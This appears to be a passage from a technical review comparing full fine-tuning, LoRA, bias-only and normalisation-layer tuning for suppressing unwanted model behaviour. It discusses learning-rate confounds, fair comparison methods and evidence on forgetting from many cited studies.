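Papers often compare methods without tuning the learning rate for each one. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, examined 64 papers on LoRA and its variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate separately for plain LoRA and nine variants, all ten reached peak scores within 1–2% of each other. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied two unlearning methods, RMU and KL Min, to a model that reads images and text. RMU clearly outperformed KL Min when both used a rate of 0.00001, at which KL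 Min seemed to have no effect, but KL Min outperformed RMU by a wide margin at 0.00005.

Neither of these studies compares LoRA with full tuning. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) make the most careful comparison of the two in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained a 400-million-parameter encoder, a model that processes text but does not generate it, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Rank-16 LoRA trained 8.1 million parameters and full tuning trained 396 million. Both used the same 29,095 examples and 15 random seeds.

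Alderete and colleagues scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe prompts and on unsafe ones. Before the experiment, they decided to call the regimes equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in scores lay entirely between -2 and +2 percentage points. At learning rates taken from earlier work, in the usual ratio of ten to one, full tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%. The interval for the difference ran from 1.17 to 2.95 points, which is partly outside that range, so the test was inconclusive.

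They then tried six learning rates for each regime on separate validation data, and each did best at a quarter of its original rate. The ten-to-one ratio between the rates was right, but using the original rates had lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points and full tuning's by only 0.2. When compared again at the better rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full tuning 84.07%. The interval for the difference now ran from −0.75 to 0.00, well within the margin. LoRA's standard deviation across seeds also fell from 1.99 points to 0.65.

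The training target also mattered. On a text-generating model of the same size, at the original learning rates, LoRA trailed full tuning by 2.65 points when both learned to output a one-word verdict. When they learned to add a sentence explaining the verdict, they were level, at 82.7% and 82.6%. Part of the gap on one-word verdicts may again be due to the learning rate, since halving it improved LoRA's result by 1.67 points.

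The study is about recognising dangerous prompts, not making a model stop answering them, and its equivalence result covers only test prompts from the same source as the training data. Its lesson about tuning the learning rate should still apply to suppression, where choosing a rate is harder. For a classifier, the best rate is the one that gives the highest accuracy. In suppression, a higher rate may remove more of the behaviour but also do more damage, so researchers can't choose a best rate until they have decided how to weigh the two.

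### How weak suppression can look gentle

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 90% of new harmful requests and scores 70% on a reasoning test. Researchers train it to refuse such requests under two regimes, A and B, and test it during training.

| Harmful requests answered | Reasoning score under A | Reasoning score under B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (original model) | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 69% | 67% |
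| 10% | 64% | 60% |

Suppose the researchers stop training after a fixed number of steps. By then regime A has reached the level of suppression in the bottom row, but regime B, whose learning rate was too low, has reached only the level in the middle row. A's final model has lost six points of reasoning and B's has lost three, so B seems to damage reasoning less, even though it does more damage than A at either level of suppression.

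Dividing the loss by the amount of suppression doesn't solve the problem. A lost 6 points for a reduction of 80, and B lost 3 for a reduction of 40, so their ratios are identical. This is misleading because the loss grows faster as suppression increases. Chew and colleagues prove something similar for knowledge a model acquired in its main training. Under certain assumptions, any required amount of forgetting causes some minimum loss of other knowledge, and doubling the forgetting more than doubles that minimum.

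This confusion is especially likely to favour the regimes with the fewest parameters. If a regime cannot suppress a behaviour fully, or if its developers borrowed a learning rate from another regime, it will probably also have fewer side effects, because its overall effect on the model is weaker.

### Equal suppression or equal retention

The direct remedy is to compare the regimes at the same level of suppression, such as the point where each model answers 10% of harmful requests. Chew and colleagues similarly define the damage from forgetting as the loss on other concepts once the target score has fallen below a threshold.

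Matching models on how often they answer direct requests can hide differences in the kind of suppression. Two models that both answer 10% of direct requests may answer very different shares of the same requests inside a story. If the threshold is near zero, a model that has only just stopped answering gets the same score as one that training has pushed much further. Some regimes may never reach the threshold, and leaving them out of the comparison would hide that result.

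Researchers can also turn the comparison round and hold the retained ability equal. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, do this after training, by mixing the original parameters with the tuned ones:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-m)\,\theta_0 + m\,\theta.$$

Setting $m = 0$ gives the original model, and $m = 1$ gives the tuned one. They choose $m$ for each method so that performance on other material is equal, then compare how much of the target material each model can still reproduce. In their example, simply raising the loss on the forget set had removed more of the target material, while NPO had retained more of the other performance, so neither method was clearly better before the adjustment. NPO was better after it. They also warn that some apparent progress in unlearning may come from removing too much or too little.

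The same mixing would work for all four fine-tuning regimes, since each produces changes that one can scale down. But it tests only models on the straight line between the original and the tuned one. A shorter training run might have reached a better model off that line.

### Equal KL divergence

KL divergence is another common scale, but its usefulness depends on the prompts used to measure it. Suppressing the behaviour necessarily causes a large divergence on the harmful prompts. If the original model gives an unwanted answer with a probability of 90%, lowering this to 50% requires a divergence over whole answers of at least 0.37, and lowering it to 10% requires at least 1.76. Holding KL equal on these prompts therefore limits how much either regime can suppress the behaviour, and does not measure side effects on other prompts.

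*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on a newly learned task, reliably predicts how much the model forgets of other things. On a simple task with handwritten digits, supervised training and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. However, those experiments compared training algorithms, so the link may not hold between tuning regimes. In the earlier worked example, the bias change and the rank-1 update had exactly the same effect on the trigger, but only the bias change altered the output on the unrelated input.

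For side effects, the divergence on ordinary text is more useful, but averaging can hide where the changes occur. A divergence of 0.01 at every position gives the same average as a divergence of 1 at one position in a hundred and 0 elsewhere, and the second could mean that the model can no longer handle one subject.

Researchers also need to state the direction, because KL divergence is not symmetric. For the drop from 90% to 50%, it is 0.37 when weighted by the original model's probabilities and 0.51 when weighted by the tuned model's. Intuitions about the two directions are unreliable. According to *Retaining by Doing* (2025), supervised training and reinforcement learning minimise opposite directions of the divergence from an ideal model. Supervised training caused more forgetting in the paper's experiments, although in theory its direction should preserve more of what a model already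 does.

### Equal update size and equal compute

Matching models by how far their parameters have moved from the original does not ensure a fair comparison, because a unit of change means different things in different parameters. In the worked example, setting a gain from 1 to 0 moves the parameters by a distance of 1. The same effect on the layer, written as a change to the weight matrix, removes the column $(2,1)$ and has a size of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2. In LoRA, the same update can correspond to different distances between the starting and final values of the two thin matrices, since different pairs can have the same product. Every update can be expressed as a change to the layer's weights and biases, but updates of equal size on that scale can still have very different effects on the output.

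Equal compute makes sense when the question is what a developer gets for a given budget. For each weight matrix of size $N \times N$, full tuning needs about $3N^2$ multiplications per token, with $N^2$ each for the forward pass, sending the gradient back to earlier layers, and calculating the matrix's own gradient. As Thinking Machines Lab explains, LoRA skips the matrix's own gradient but adds $6Nr$ multiplications for its thin matrices, so at low rank it needs slightly more than two thirds as many as full tuning. With $N = 4{,}096$, it needs 67% as many at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. Bias-only and normalisation-layer tuning also skip the matrix gradients and should need about two thirds as many as full tuning.

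With equal compute, LoRA, normalisation-layer tuning and bias-only tuning could therefore take up to one and a half times as many steps as full tuning. The extra steps may increase suppression, damage, or both, so matching compute doesn't prevent a method from seeming less damaging only because it suppresses the behaviour less. Matching compute also leaves out the search for a good learning rate, which can be more delicate for LoRA.

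### Whole trade-off curves

A trade-off curve avoids having to choose a single level of suppression for the comparison. Researchers train models under each regime with several learning rates and training lengths, test many checkpoints, and record the best retained ability at each level of suppression, as some have done for refusal training. In the invented example, A's curve lies above B's at both levels, so A is the better choice at either one. If the curves cross, the better regime depends on how much suppression the developer needs.

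To compare the curves fairly, each regime needs a similar number of trials over a range wide enough to include its best learning rate. A regime tried with 50 settings has more chances of a lucky result than one tried with 10. Selecting the best points on the same test data used to report them exaggerates the results. Alderete and colleagues estimate that choosing a learning rate on their test data could by itself have produced an apparent gain of 1.03 points, about half the original gap between LoRA and full tuning. It is safer to choose the settings on one set of prompts, retrain with new seeds, and measure both suppression and side effects on another set.

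## How do the four regimes rank on ordinary tasks at small parameter counts?

On ordinary tasks, LoRA usually comes close to full tuning. Normalisation-layer tuning and bias-only tuning usually score lower, by one point to more than 25, and neither consistently beats the other. Most of the evidence dates from 2021 to 2024 and comes from older models such as BERT. These experiments teach models new tasks, so they measure what a model can learn under each regime and are only weak evidence of what it can suppress.

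### All four regimes on one model

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, tested all four regimes on T0-3B, a three-billion-parameter model already trained to follow written instructions for many tasks. They trained it on 20 to 70 examples of a new task, then measured how often it assigned the highest probability to the right answer. They repeated this with five different sets of examples.

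LoRA had rank 4 and covered all the attention and MLP matrices. The bias-only version also trained the normalisation layers. T0 derives from T5, which has no bias terms and normalises without an offset. Bias-only tuning therefore has to add biases, and normalisation-layer tuning trains only gains, as it would in Llama.

The table gives the median accuracy in per cent on seven of the tasks. The figure in brackets is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results.

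| Task | Full tuning (3B) | LoRA (9.1M) | Biases and gains (1.3M) | Gains (250K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze (pick a story's ending) | 93.6 (2.5) | 93.1 (2.0) | 92.8 (0.9) | 92.7 (0.8) |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 77.6 (1.4) | 79.1 (1.8) | 76.2 (3.6) | 75.1 (1.8) |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 61.5 (8.7) | 59.6 (12.5) | 64.4 (3.9) | 60.6 (8.7) |
| COPA (pick a cause or effect) | 81.0 (3.0) | 87.0 (3.0) | 81.0 (4.0) | 82.0 (1.0) |
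| Winogrande (fill a gap, two options) | 56.5 (2.2) | 57.9 (3.6) | 50.9 (0.1) | 51.8 (1.3) |
| HellaSwag (what happens next?) | 46.1 (4.8) | 47.0 (2.0) | 35.5 (2.3) | 34.6 (2.3) |
| CB (does the writer hold a claim true?) | 89.3 (1.8) | 87.5 (1.8) | 60.7 (1.8) | 57.1 (3.6) |
| Average of all 11 scores | 62.7 | 63.0 | 56.4 | 56.0 |

LoRA and full tuning are level on average. The two small regimes trail by more than six points, but the gap varies by task. They score nearly as well on StoryCloze and RTE, but do little better than guessing on Winogrande. On WSC, the spread is too wide to rank the regimes. CB and HellaSwag together account for just over half of the total gap between LoRA and the bias version. CB has only 56 test questions, so its 27-point gap amounts to 15 questions. Adding about a million biases to the gains raised the average by only 0.4 points.

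The small regimes had less training than LoRA, so their results don't establish that they lack capacity. Liu and colleagues trained LoRA for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.003, and the other three regimes for 300 steps at 0.0003. The lower rate may suit full tuning but be too low for regimes with so few parameters.

Another result from the same experiments counts against a simple shortage of parameters as the explanation. Liu and colleagues introduced (IA)³, which learns to rescale the keys, the values and the hidden units of the MLP. It trains 540,000 parameters, fewer than bias-only tuning, and averaged 64.1, above all four regimes. Their recipe for it uses LoRA's longer schedule and higher learning rate, so the better result could come from those settings or from where (IA)³ places its parameters. The experiments do not separate the two.

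### Results on BERT, 2021 to 2024

The early results that supported tuning very few parameters were much better than these. Ben-Zaken and colleagues compared bias-only tuning with full tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. On BERT-base, bias-only tuning averaged 82.4 and full tuning 82.3. On BERT-large, the averages were 84.2 and 84.1. On RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same type, full tuning did better, averaging 85.3 to bias-only tuning's 84.6.

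Bias-only and full tuning nearly tied on BERT overall, but their ranking varied with dataset size. On BERT-base, bias-only tuning did better on small datasets, such as RTE with 2,500 examples (72.3 against 70.5), and worse on large ones, such as a set of 364,000 question pairs (84.0 against 87.1). Ben-Zaken and colleagues checked this by training on increasing portions of one question-answering dataset. Bias-only tuning led when there was little data, and full tuning overtook it as the amount grew. Datasets for teaching refusal are often small, so bias-only tuning might work well for suppression if this pattern carried over to current models.

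Two later studies added normalisation-layer tuning. ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024), in *LayerNorm*, first fine-tuned all of BERT-large and found that, on most tasks, the LayerNorm after the MLP changed more than any other component. They then trained only that component and compared it with bias-only and full tuning, trying four learning rates for each regime. LayerNorm tuning trained 51,202 parameters, about 1/6,500 of the 333,581,314 trained in full tuning, and bias-only tuning trained 274,434. Averaged over the nine GLUE test scores, full tuning reached 80.9, bias-only tuning 79.9 and LayerNorm tuning 79.2.

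ValizadehAslani and Liang found no statistically significant difference between normalisation-layer tuning and bias-only tuning, but their test was weak. It treated the nine scores of each regime as unrelated samples instead of pairing them, so the large differences between easy and hard tasks hid the small differences between regimes. Bias-only tuning scored higher in eight of the nine pairs. A sign test on those pairs gives a p-value of about 0.04, though two of the pairs come from the same task and so are not independent.

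Qi, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models*, had earlier found the opposite order. On eight tasks with BERT-large, LayerNorm tuning averaged 76.1 and bias-only tuning 74.8. Full tuning averaged 79.9, and adapters, small trainable networks inserted into the model, averaged 78.2 with about ten times as many parameters as LayerNorm tuning. Most of LayerNorm tuning's lead over bias-only tuning came from one dataset, SICK, where it scored 85.8 against 77.8. On the smaller BERT-base, the SICK advantage disappeared, but LayerNorm tuning still led on average, by 74.3 to 72.2.

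The learning rates may have favoured LayerNorm tuning, Qi and colleagues' own method. On the BERT tasks they also tried it at a rate of 0.01, ten times the highest rate they tried for the other methods, because they found that it sometimes needed a higher rate. But on GPT-2, a text-generating model, they used the same rate for every method, and LayerNorm tuning still did better than bias-only tuning. When summarising dialogues, it scored 42.8 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries, against 39.3 for bias-only tuning and 44.7 for full tuning.

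Both studies trained the LayerNorm offsets as well as the gains. ValizadehAslani and Liang measured Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the model's predictions depend on each LayerNorm parameter, and found more of it in the offsets than in the gains. The studies' good results may be largely due to the offsets, which Llama does not have.

### Are bias terms and gains special?

Early controls suggested that bias terms and gains are unusually good places to intervene, because training the same number of randomly chosen parameters worked less well. In Ben-Zaken and colleagues' experiments on BERT-base, individually chosen random parameters scored about four points below the bias terms, and choosing whole rows and columns at random narrowed the gap to about three. Training only the classifier on top of a frozen BERT gave 62.1, so the individually chosen parameters still provided about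 four fifths of the improvement that the bias terms did. In ValizadehAslani and Liang's control, 51,202 random parameters averaged 75.7 on the test tasks, 3.5 points below LayerNorm tuning.

Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, cast doubt on these controls. They tuned RoBERTa-base on four tasks with five random seeds. They searched for the best learning rate separately for every method and task, widening the range whenever the best rate lay at its edge. Full tuning averaged 94.3 and rank-4 LoRA 93.5. Tuning a random subset of parameters, about as many as there are bias terms, averaged 93.0, which was not significantly different from the 92.7 for tuning the bias terms themselves.

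The likely reason is that random parameters need a much higher learning rate. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the best rate was 0.007 for the random subset and 0.0007 for the bias terms. ValizadehAslani and Liang had tried nothing above 0.001 for their random parameters. The learning rate may therefore explain part of the drop that Ben-Zaken and colleagues saw, which weakens the earlier inference that the choice of parameters alone caused it.

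The number of trained parameters could also explain some of the disagreement. Ploner and Akbik found that random subsets performed worse than chosen ones when very few parameters were trained, and LayerNorm tuning trains only about a fifth as many as bias-only tuning. So which parameters are trained may matter most when there are very few of them.

### Newer experiments

Researchers have since lost much of their interest in bias-only tuning. A survey table in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists LoRA as "Standard" and BitFit as "Historical". Bias-only tuning now appears mainly as a baseline in papers that propose new versions of LoRA, where its settings may be chosen less carefully than those of the proposed method.

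*LAARA* (2026) compares LoRA with bias-only tuning on Llama-3.2-3B, trained to solve mathematics problems. LoRA reached 24.5% accuracy and bias-only tuning reached 19.4%, but LoRA trained about 47 times as many parameters (4,587,520 compared with 98,304).

The same paper also compares the methods on GLUE, where the parameter totals are much closer, at 887,042 for LoRA and 619,778 for bias-only tuning. LoRA scored higher on all eight tasks and averaged 87.7, against 85.4 for bias-only tuning and 86.5 for full tuning. However, both totals appear to include a new classifier of about 592,000 parameters, which would leave about 295,000 for LoRA and 28,000 for the biases. Those remainders fit a model with 12 layers and a width of 768. On that reading, LoRA still trained about ten times as many parameters inside the model.

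The supplement to *1LoRA*, which proposes a simplified form of rank-1 LoRA, provides a fairer test of LoRA against bias-only tuning. When Llama 2 was trained on mathematics problems, LoRA on the query, key and value matrices alone reached a loss of 0.20 with 786,430 parameters, while bias-only tuning reached 0.22 with 1.36 million. On a larger Llama 2, LoRA reached 0.17 and bias-only tuning 0.19, and LoRA again trained 42% fewer parameters. LoRA's advantage here cannot come from having more parameters. The result is consistent with the algebra for a single layer, where the change made by even a rank-1 update depends on the input and the change made by a bias does not. However, a poorly chosen learning rate for the biases could produce the same result.

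*1LoRA* also tests all four regimes, but only on models that process images:

| Regime | Image classification, accuracy | Depth estimation, error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full tuning | 98.3% | 1.92 |
| LoRA | 98.1% | 2.25 |
| Bias-only tuning | 97.0% | 4.81 |
| Normalisation-layer tuning | 97.7% | 13.25 |

In the depth task, a model trained to judge distances in indoor scenes had to learn to judge them in street scenes. Normalisation-layer tuning failed badly at this task, although it beat bias-only tuning at classification.

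That failure may be due to a problem in training rather than a limit of normalisation layers. When the researchers added trainable scales to 1LoRA, its error on the same task rose from 2.20 to 12.40. Training must have gone wrong there, because leaving the scales at their starting values could have matched the better result. Normalisation layers combined with 1LoRA gave an error of 2.19, slightly better than 1LoRA alone.

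The broadest recent comparison on a language model is *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025), which tests seven methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These include LoRA, bias-only tuning and normalisation-layer tuning, but not full tuning. The 27 datasets cover mathematics and programming as well as the older language tasks, a more demanding range than GLUE. However, the default learning rate is 0.00005 for every method, and Ploner and Akbik's results make a ranking at one shared rate hard to interpret, particularly for the regimes that train the fewest parameters.

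Belanec and colleagues also propose a combined score that lowers a method's accuracy according to how many parameters it trains, how much memory it needs and how slowly the tuned model runs. The top method depends on how heavily each penalty counts, and LoRA came first when they reduced the penalty for trained parameters. A developer who wants to suppress a dangerous behaviour probably cares little about saving a few megabytes, so this score may not be the right way to rank methods for that purpose.

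### Learning one task and keeping the rest

Ploner and Akbik also checked for side effects, in two ways, after tuning RoBERTa on a first task.

The first check measured how well a small new network, trained on top of the frozen tuned model, could fill in missing words, which was the model's original task. The new network could undo a simple rearrangement of the model's internal vectors, so such a change would not count as damage. The score fell by 0.058 after full tuning, 0.074 after LoRA, 0.068 after tuning a random subset and 0.120 after bias-only tuning.

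Bias-only tuning thus did about twice as much damage as full tuning on this measure, even though it overfitted least on the first task, with by far the smallest gap between training and test scores (0.7 points, against 4.0 for full tuning). Ploner and Akbik suggest that a regime that trains few parameters has to change each of them more drastically to learn the same task.

In a second, milder check, Ploner and Akbik took the tuned models and fully fine-tuned them on a second task. Compared with starting from the untouched RoBERTa, the final score was 0.20 points lower after full tuning, 0.26 points lower after bias-only tuning, and 2.7 points lower after LoRA, with a margin of error of 2.9 for LoRA. They conclude that training a selected subset of parameters impairs adaptation to new tasks, but the bias-only result hardly supports this. Their stronger evidence is the loss in word prediction,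 which they measured without further training that could repair the model.

### Is there a four-way test of suppression?

No such test at matched parameter counts appears to exist, but the T0 experiments contain a small piece of four-way evidence. Liu and colleagues ran them with and without a loss term that pushes down wrong answers. For each token of a wrong answer, the term adds

$$-\log\left(1 - P_\theta(\text{token} \mid x)\right),$$

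averaged over all such tokens, where $x$ stands for the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. It is large when the model gives a wrong token a high probability and close to zero when the probability is low. Unlike the plainest method of forgetting, it therefore stops pushing once the model has dropped the unwanted answer.

| Regime | Average without the term | Average with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
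| Full tuning | 60.66 | 62.71 | 2.05 |
| LoRA | 61.01 | 62.96 | 1.95 |
| Biases and gains | 56.08 | 56.43 | 0.35 |
| Gains | 55.86 | 56.03 | 0.17 |

Full tuning and LoRA gained about two points from learning which answers to avoid, while normalisation-layer tuning and bias-only tuning gained almost nothing. This could be because the two smaller regimes struggle to suppress an answer on some inputs without suppressing it on others, or because they were trained for 300 steps at too low a learning rate. The differences are small compared with the spread on individual tasks, and they measure accuracy in choosing among listed answers, not refusal of harmful requests.

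## How far does each regime move behaviour it was not trained on?

After one round of training, LoRA usually disturbs a model's other abilities less than full tuning does. Full tuning can disturb them less with a different learning rate or dataset, or after several successive rounds. There is very little evidence about normalisation-layer tuning and bias-only tuning.

Refusal training may weaken a model's reasoning, and removing a fact may damage its knowledge of related facts. Most experiments on side effects, however, teach a model something new, such as programming or medicine, rather than suppress a behaviour, and then test what else has changed. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities "forgetting".

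### Does LoRA forget less, or only learn less?

The best-known comparison is by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama 2 7B on programming and on mathematics, using continued pretraining and instruction tuning for each. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used pairs of questions and answers (73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics) for up to 16 passes. They applied LoRA at rank 16, 64 or 256 to all the attention and MLP matrices, and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

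The measure of learning was the share of Python or school mathematics problems the model solved. The measure of forgetting was its average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

| Training data | Best score on new skill, full tuning | Best score on new skill, LoRA | Score on old skills, full tuning | Score on old skills, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
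| Programming questions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics questions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

All LoRA results use rank 256 except the 50.9%, which uses rank 64. The scores on old skills usually come from late in training, so they are not always from the model that scored best on the new skill.

LoRA preserved old skills better than full tuning, by 7 to 10 points after training on programming but by less than one point after training on mathematics. Biderman and colleagues call it trivial that a model which changes less also forgets less, so they drew trade-off curves of old skills against new ones for every length of training.

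LoRA had the better curves only for programming. On programming questions, rank-256 LoRA learned as much as full tuning and forgot less. On Python code, full tuning seemed to forget more at any score that LoRA could reach, although LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same score as full tuning did with 4 billion. On mathematics questions, full tuning had a slightly better curve. On mathematical web pages, the curves roughly overlapped, but full tuning went on to reach much higher scores without forgetting more. Biderman and colleagues say that these differences make a general conclusion difficult.

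They also compared LoRA with full tuning that used one of two standard ways to prevent overfitting: weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On programming questions, full tuning with either method learned and forgot about as much as plain full tuning, while rank-256 LoRA learned as much and forgot less. When each model wrote 50 solutions to a problem, the fully tuned model gave fewer distinct solutions than the original model, and the LoRA model fell in between. This is a rough measure, since two solutions count as distinct even if they differ only in layout.

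### New directions in the weight matrices

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, examined the weight matrices to find what causes LoRA to forget. They studied the Llama 2 models from the previous experiment, along with RoBERTa models that they trained on six classification tasks.

Their tool is the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

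$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each part reads the input along one direction, $v_i$, and writes to the output along another, $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is its strength. Shuttleworth and colleagues decomposed each matrix before and after fine-tuning, took the ten strongest output directions of the tuned matrix, and compared each with all the original ones. They call a tuned direction $u$ an "intruder dimension" if

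$$\max_i \cos(u, u_i) < \epsilon,$$

where the $u_i$ are the original directions and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that they varied.

A direction can be new even when the original directions already span the whole space. For example, a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each, so it doesn't resemble any of them.

LoRA produced such directions in Llama 2 at ranks up to 256, and full tuning almost never did. At rank 2,048, the model trained on mathematics had none. This may be because a concentrated update can add a direction about as strong as the strongest original ones, while an update of the same size spread over many directions changes them only slightly. If an update of size $F$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) uses a single direction, its singular value is $F$. If it is spread evenly over 4,096 directions, each has a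 singular value of only $F/64$.

On the six RoBERTa tasks, LoRA and full tuning reached equivalent accuracy, but the fully tuned models became worse than the LoRA models at predicting words in the kind of text RoBERTa was originally trained on. So on these tasks, LoRA did not forget less merely because it had learned less.

Among LoRA models, however, those with more new directions forgot more. The correlation was 0.97 for rank-8 LoRA on one RoBERTa task, across several learning rates and training lengths, and 0.59 for the Llama 2 models. Accuracy on the new task had no significant correlation with the number of new directions. At high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full tuning. Fixing LoRA's scaling constant $\alpha$ at 8 instead of twice the rank gave about the same accuracy on the new task but more forgetting.

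Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether the new directions cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a rank-256 model trained on mathematics, reducing these directions to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse.

That last comparison is weak evidence. Weakening an original direction, which the model had before fine-tuning, should damage old abilities, while weakening a new direction partly undoes the fine-tuning and should restore them. The small loss of accuracy is more informative because it means that much of the update's strength was not needed for the new task. This may not hold for suppression, where weakening the update could bring the unwanted behaviour back.

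The order of the regimes also changed when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in succession, merging LoRA's update into the model after each task and starting a new update for the next. LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full tuning did, and the lowest ranks did worst. A developer who suppresses several behaviours in turn in the same model might see a similar effect.

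### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

*RL's Razor* proposes using the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the training task, to predict damage elsewhere. A single number that did this would make the regimes easier to compare. The paper's main test used a small network that had learned to classify images of clothes and to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The network was then trained further on only the digits, and forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on clothes.

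The digit task has many perfect solutions. For an image of a 4, any even digit counts as correct, so networks with equal accuracy can have very different output probabilities. We can therefore separate how well a network has learned from how far it has moved. For each measure, the table shows how much of the variation in forgetting was explained by a fitted curve.

| Measure of change | Variation explained |
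|---|---|
| KL divergence, weighted by the original model | 96% |
| KL divergence, weighted by the tuned model | 93% |
| Size of weight change (three measures) | 34% to 58% |
| Size of change in internal activations (two measures) | 52% to 55% |

Another experiment supports the view that lower KL divergence from the original network causes less forgetting. The researchers calculated which of the perfectly accurate answer patterns had the lowest KL divergence, then used those answers for supervised training. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which had previously done best. In language models trained on mathematics, science and the use of software tools, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

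If this rule held across regimes, the choice of regime would matter only through the KL divergence it produces on the new task. A developer could then compare LoRA with bias-only tuning without testing any other ability. But the experiments did not test whether low rank makes a difference, because every training algorithm in them produced full-rank weight changes.

*Retaining by Doing* found a weaker link. Across its models, training methods and datasets, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting, which accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Each estimate of KL divergence used only 100 examples, so noise may have lowered the correlation. Even so, KL divergence on the training task is more useful as an early warning than for ranking the regimes.

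### Why freezing parameters can help or hurt

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, developed a method for choosing training examples that cause few side effects. Part of their mathematics also applies to choosing parameters. They take a set of reference prompts on which the model should stay the same. For a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$, the average KL divergence on those prompts is approximately

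$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta.$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information, the measure of sensitivity that ValizadehAslani and Liang applied to LayerNorm parameters.

One of their artificial examples has two parameters, the first of which is 25 times as sensitive as the second, so $D = \tfrac{1}{2}(25a^2 + b^2)$ for a change of $(a, b)$. Both are equally useful for the new task. Suppose that training must achieve a total change of $a + b = 1$:

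| Parameters trained | Change $(a, b)$ | Drift $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive one only | $(1, 0)$ | 12.5 |
| Insensitive one only | $(0, 1)$ | 0.5 |
| Both, by plain gradient descent | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 3.25 |
| Both, with the least possible drift | $(0.04, 0.96)$ | 0.48 |

Training both parameters can achieve the lowest drift, but plain gradient descent optimises only for the new task and moves both equally. This causes more drift than training the insensitive parameter alone, but less than training the sensitive one alone. Full tuning could likewise always match the side effects of a restricted regime, but ordinary training doesn't optimise for that. A restricted regime reduces side effects if it freezes the sensitive parameters, and increases them if it trains mainly those.

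A developer can also penalise drift directly. In an experiment on medical questions, Jung and colleagues added the KL divergence on reference prompts to the training loss. With one method of selecting examples, this gave a divergence of 1.5 and a gain of 3.0 points on the medical test. Without the penalty, two selection methods gave gains of 3.4 and 3.6 points but divergences of 4.0 and 4.2. All these models used LoRA, so the difference did not come from the regime.

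*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) similarly reports that plain LoRA lost a substantial part of its accuracy on earlier material. Penalising changes to the parameters that matter most for that material recovered about 4 percentage points, so some of the forgetting was evidently avoidable. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further but slowed or limited learning.

### Comparisons without a clear winner

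Jung and colleagues also compared LoRA with full tuning on the medical task. Their reference tests covered truthfulness and stereotypes. Figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Regime | Medical questions | Reference tests |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 44.3% ± 1.4 | 36.8% ± 3.6 |
| Full tuning | 37.5% ± 3.9 | 38.9% ± 2.4 |

Here LoRA learned more than full tuning and scored lower on the reference tests, the reverse of what Biderman and colleagues found, but the difference on those tests is well within the spread between runs. Jung and colleagues list one learning rate, 0.0002, for all runs. If that includes full tuning, it may explain full tuning's poor medical score, because full tuning usually needs about a tenth of LoRA's rate.

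They also warn that higher reference accuracy does not establish smaller drift, because a model can move far from the original and still improve. When they trained a model on emotional conversations, for instance, its score on school mathematics rose by 8.4 points. Similar amounts of drift can also do different amounts of harm. The two medical models with divergences of 4.0 and 4.2 lost 3.5 and 8.1 points respectively on the reference tests.

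In *Least but not Last* (2026), whether LoRA or full tuning forgot more depended on the comparison. In one, both reached about 92.9% accuracy, and LoRA forgot more (6.6 against 5.3 on the paper's scale). In another, LoRA was more accurate (90.1% against 87.6%) and forgot less (0.4 against 2.7). Variants of LoRA differed far more from one another than plain LoRA did from full tuning, with forgetting in the first comparison ranging from 2.1 to 47.7. Many of these variants differ mainly in which part of the original weight matrix they start from, so details within a regime can matter more than the choice of regime.

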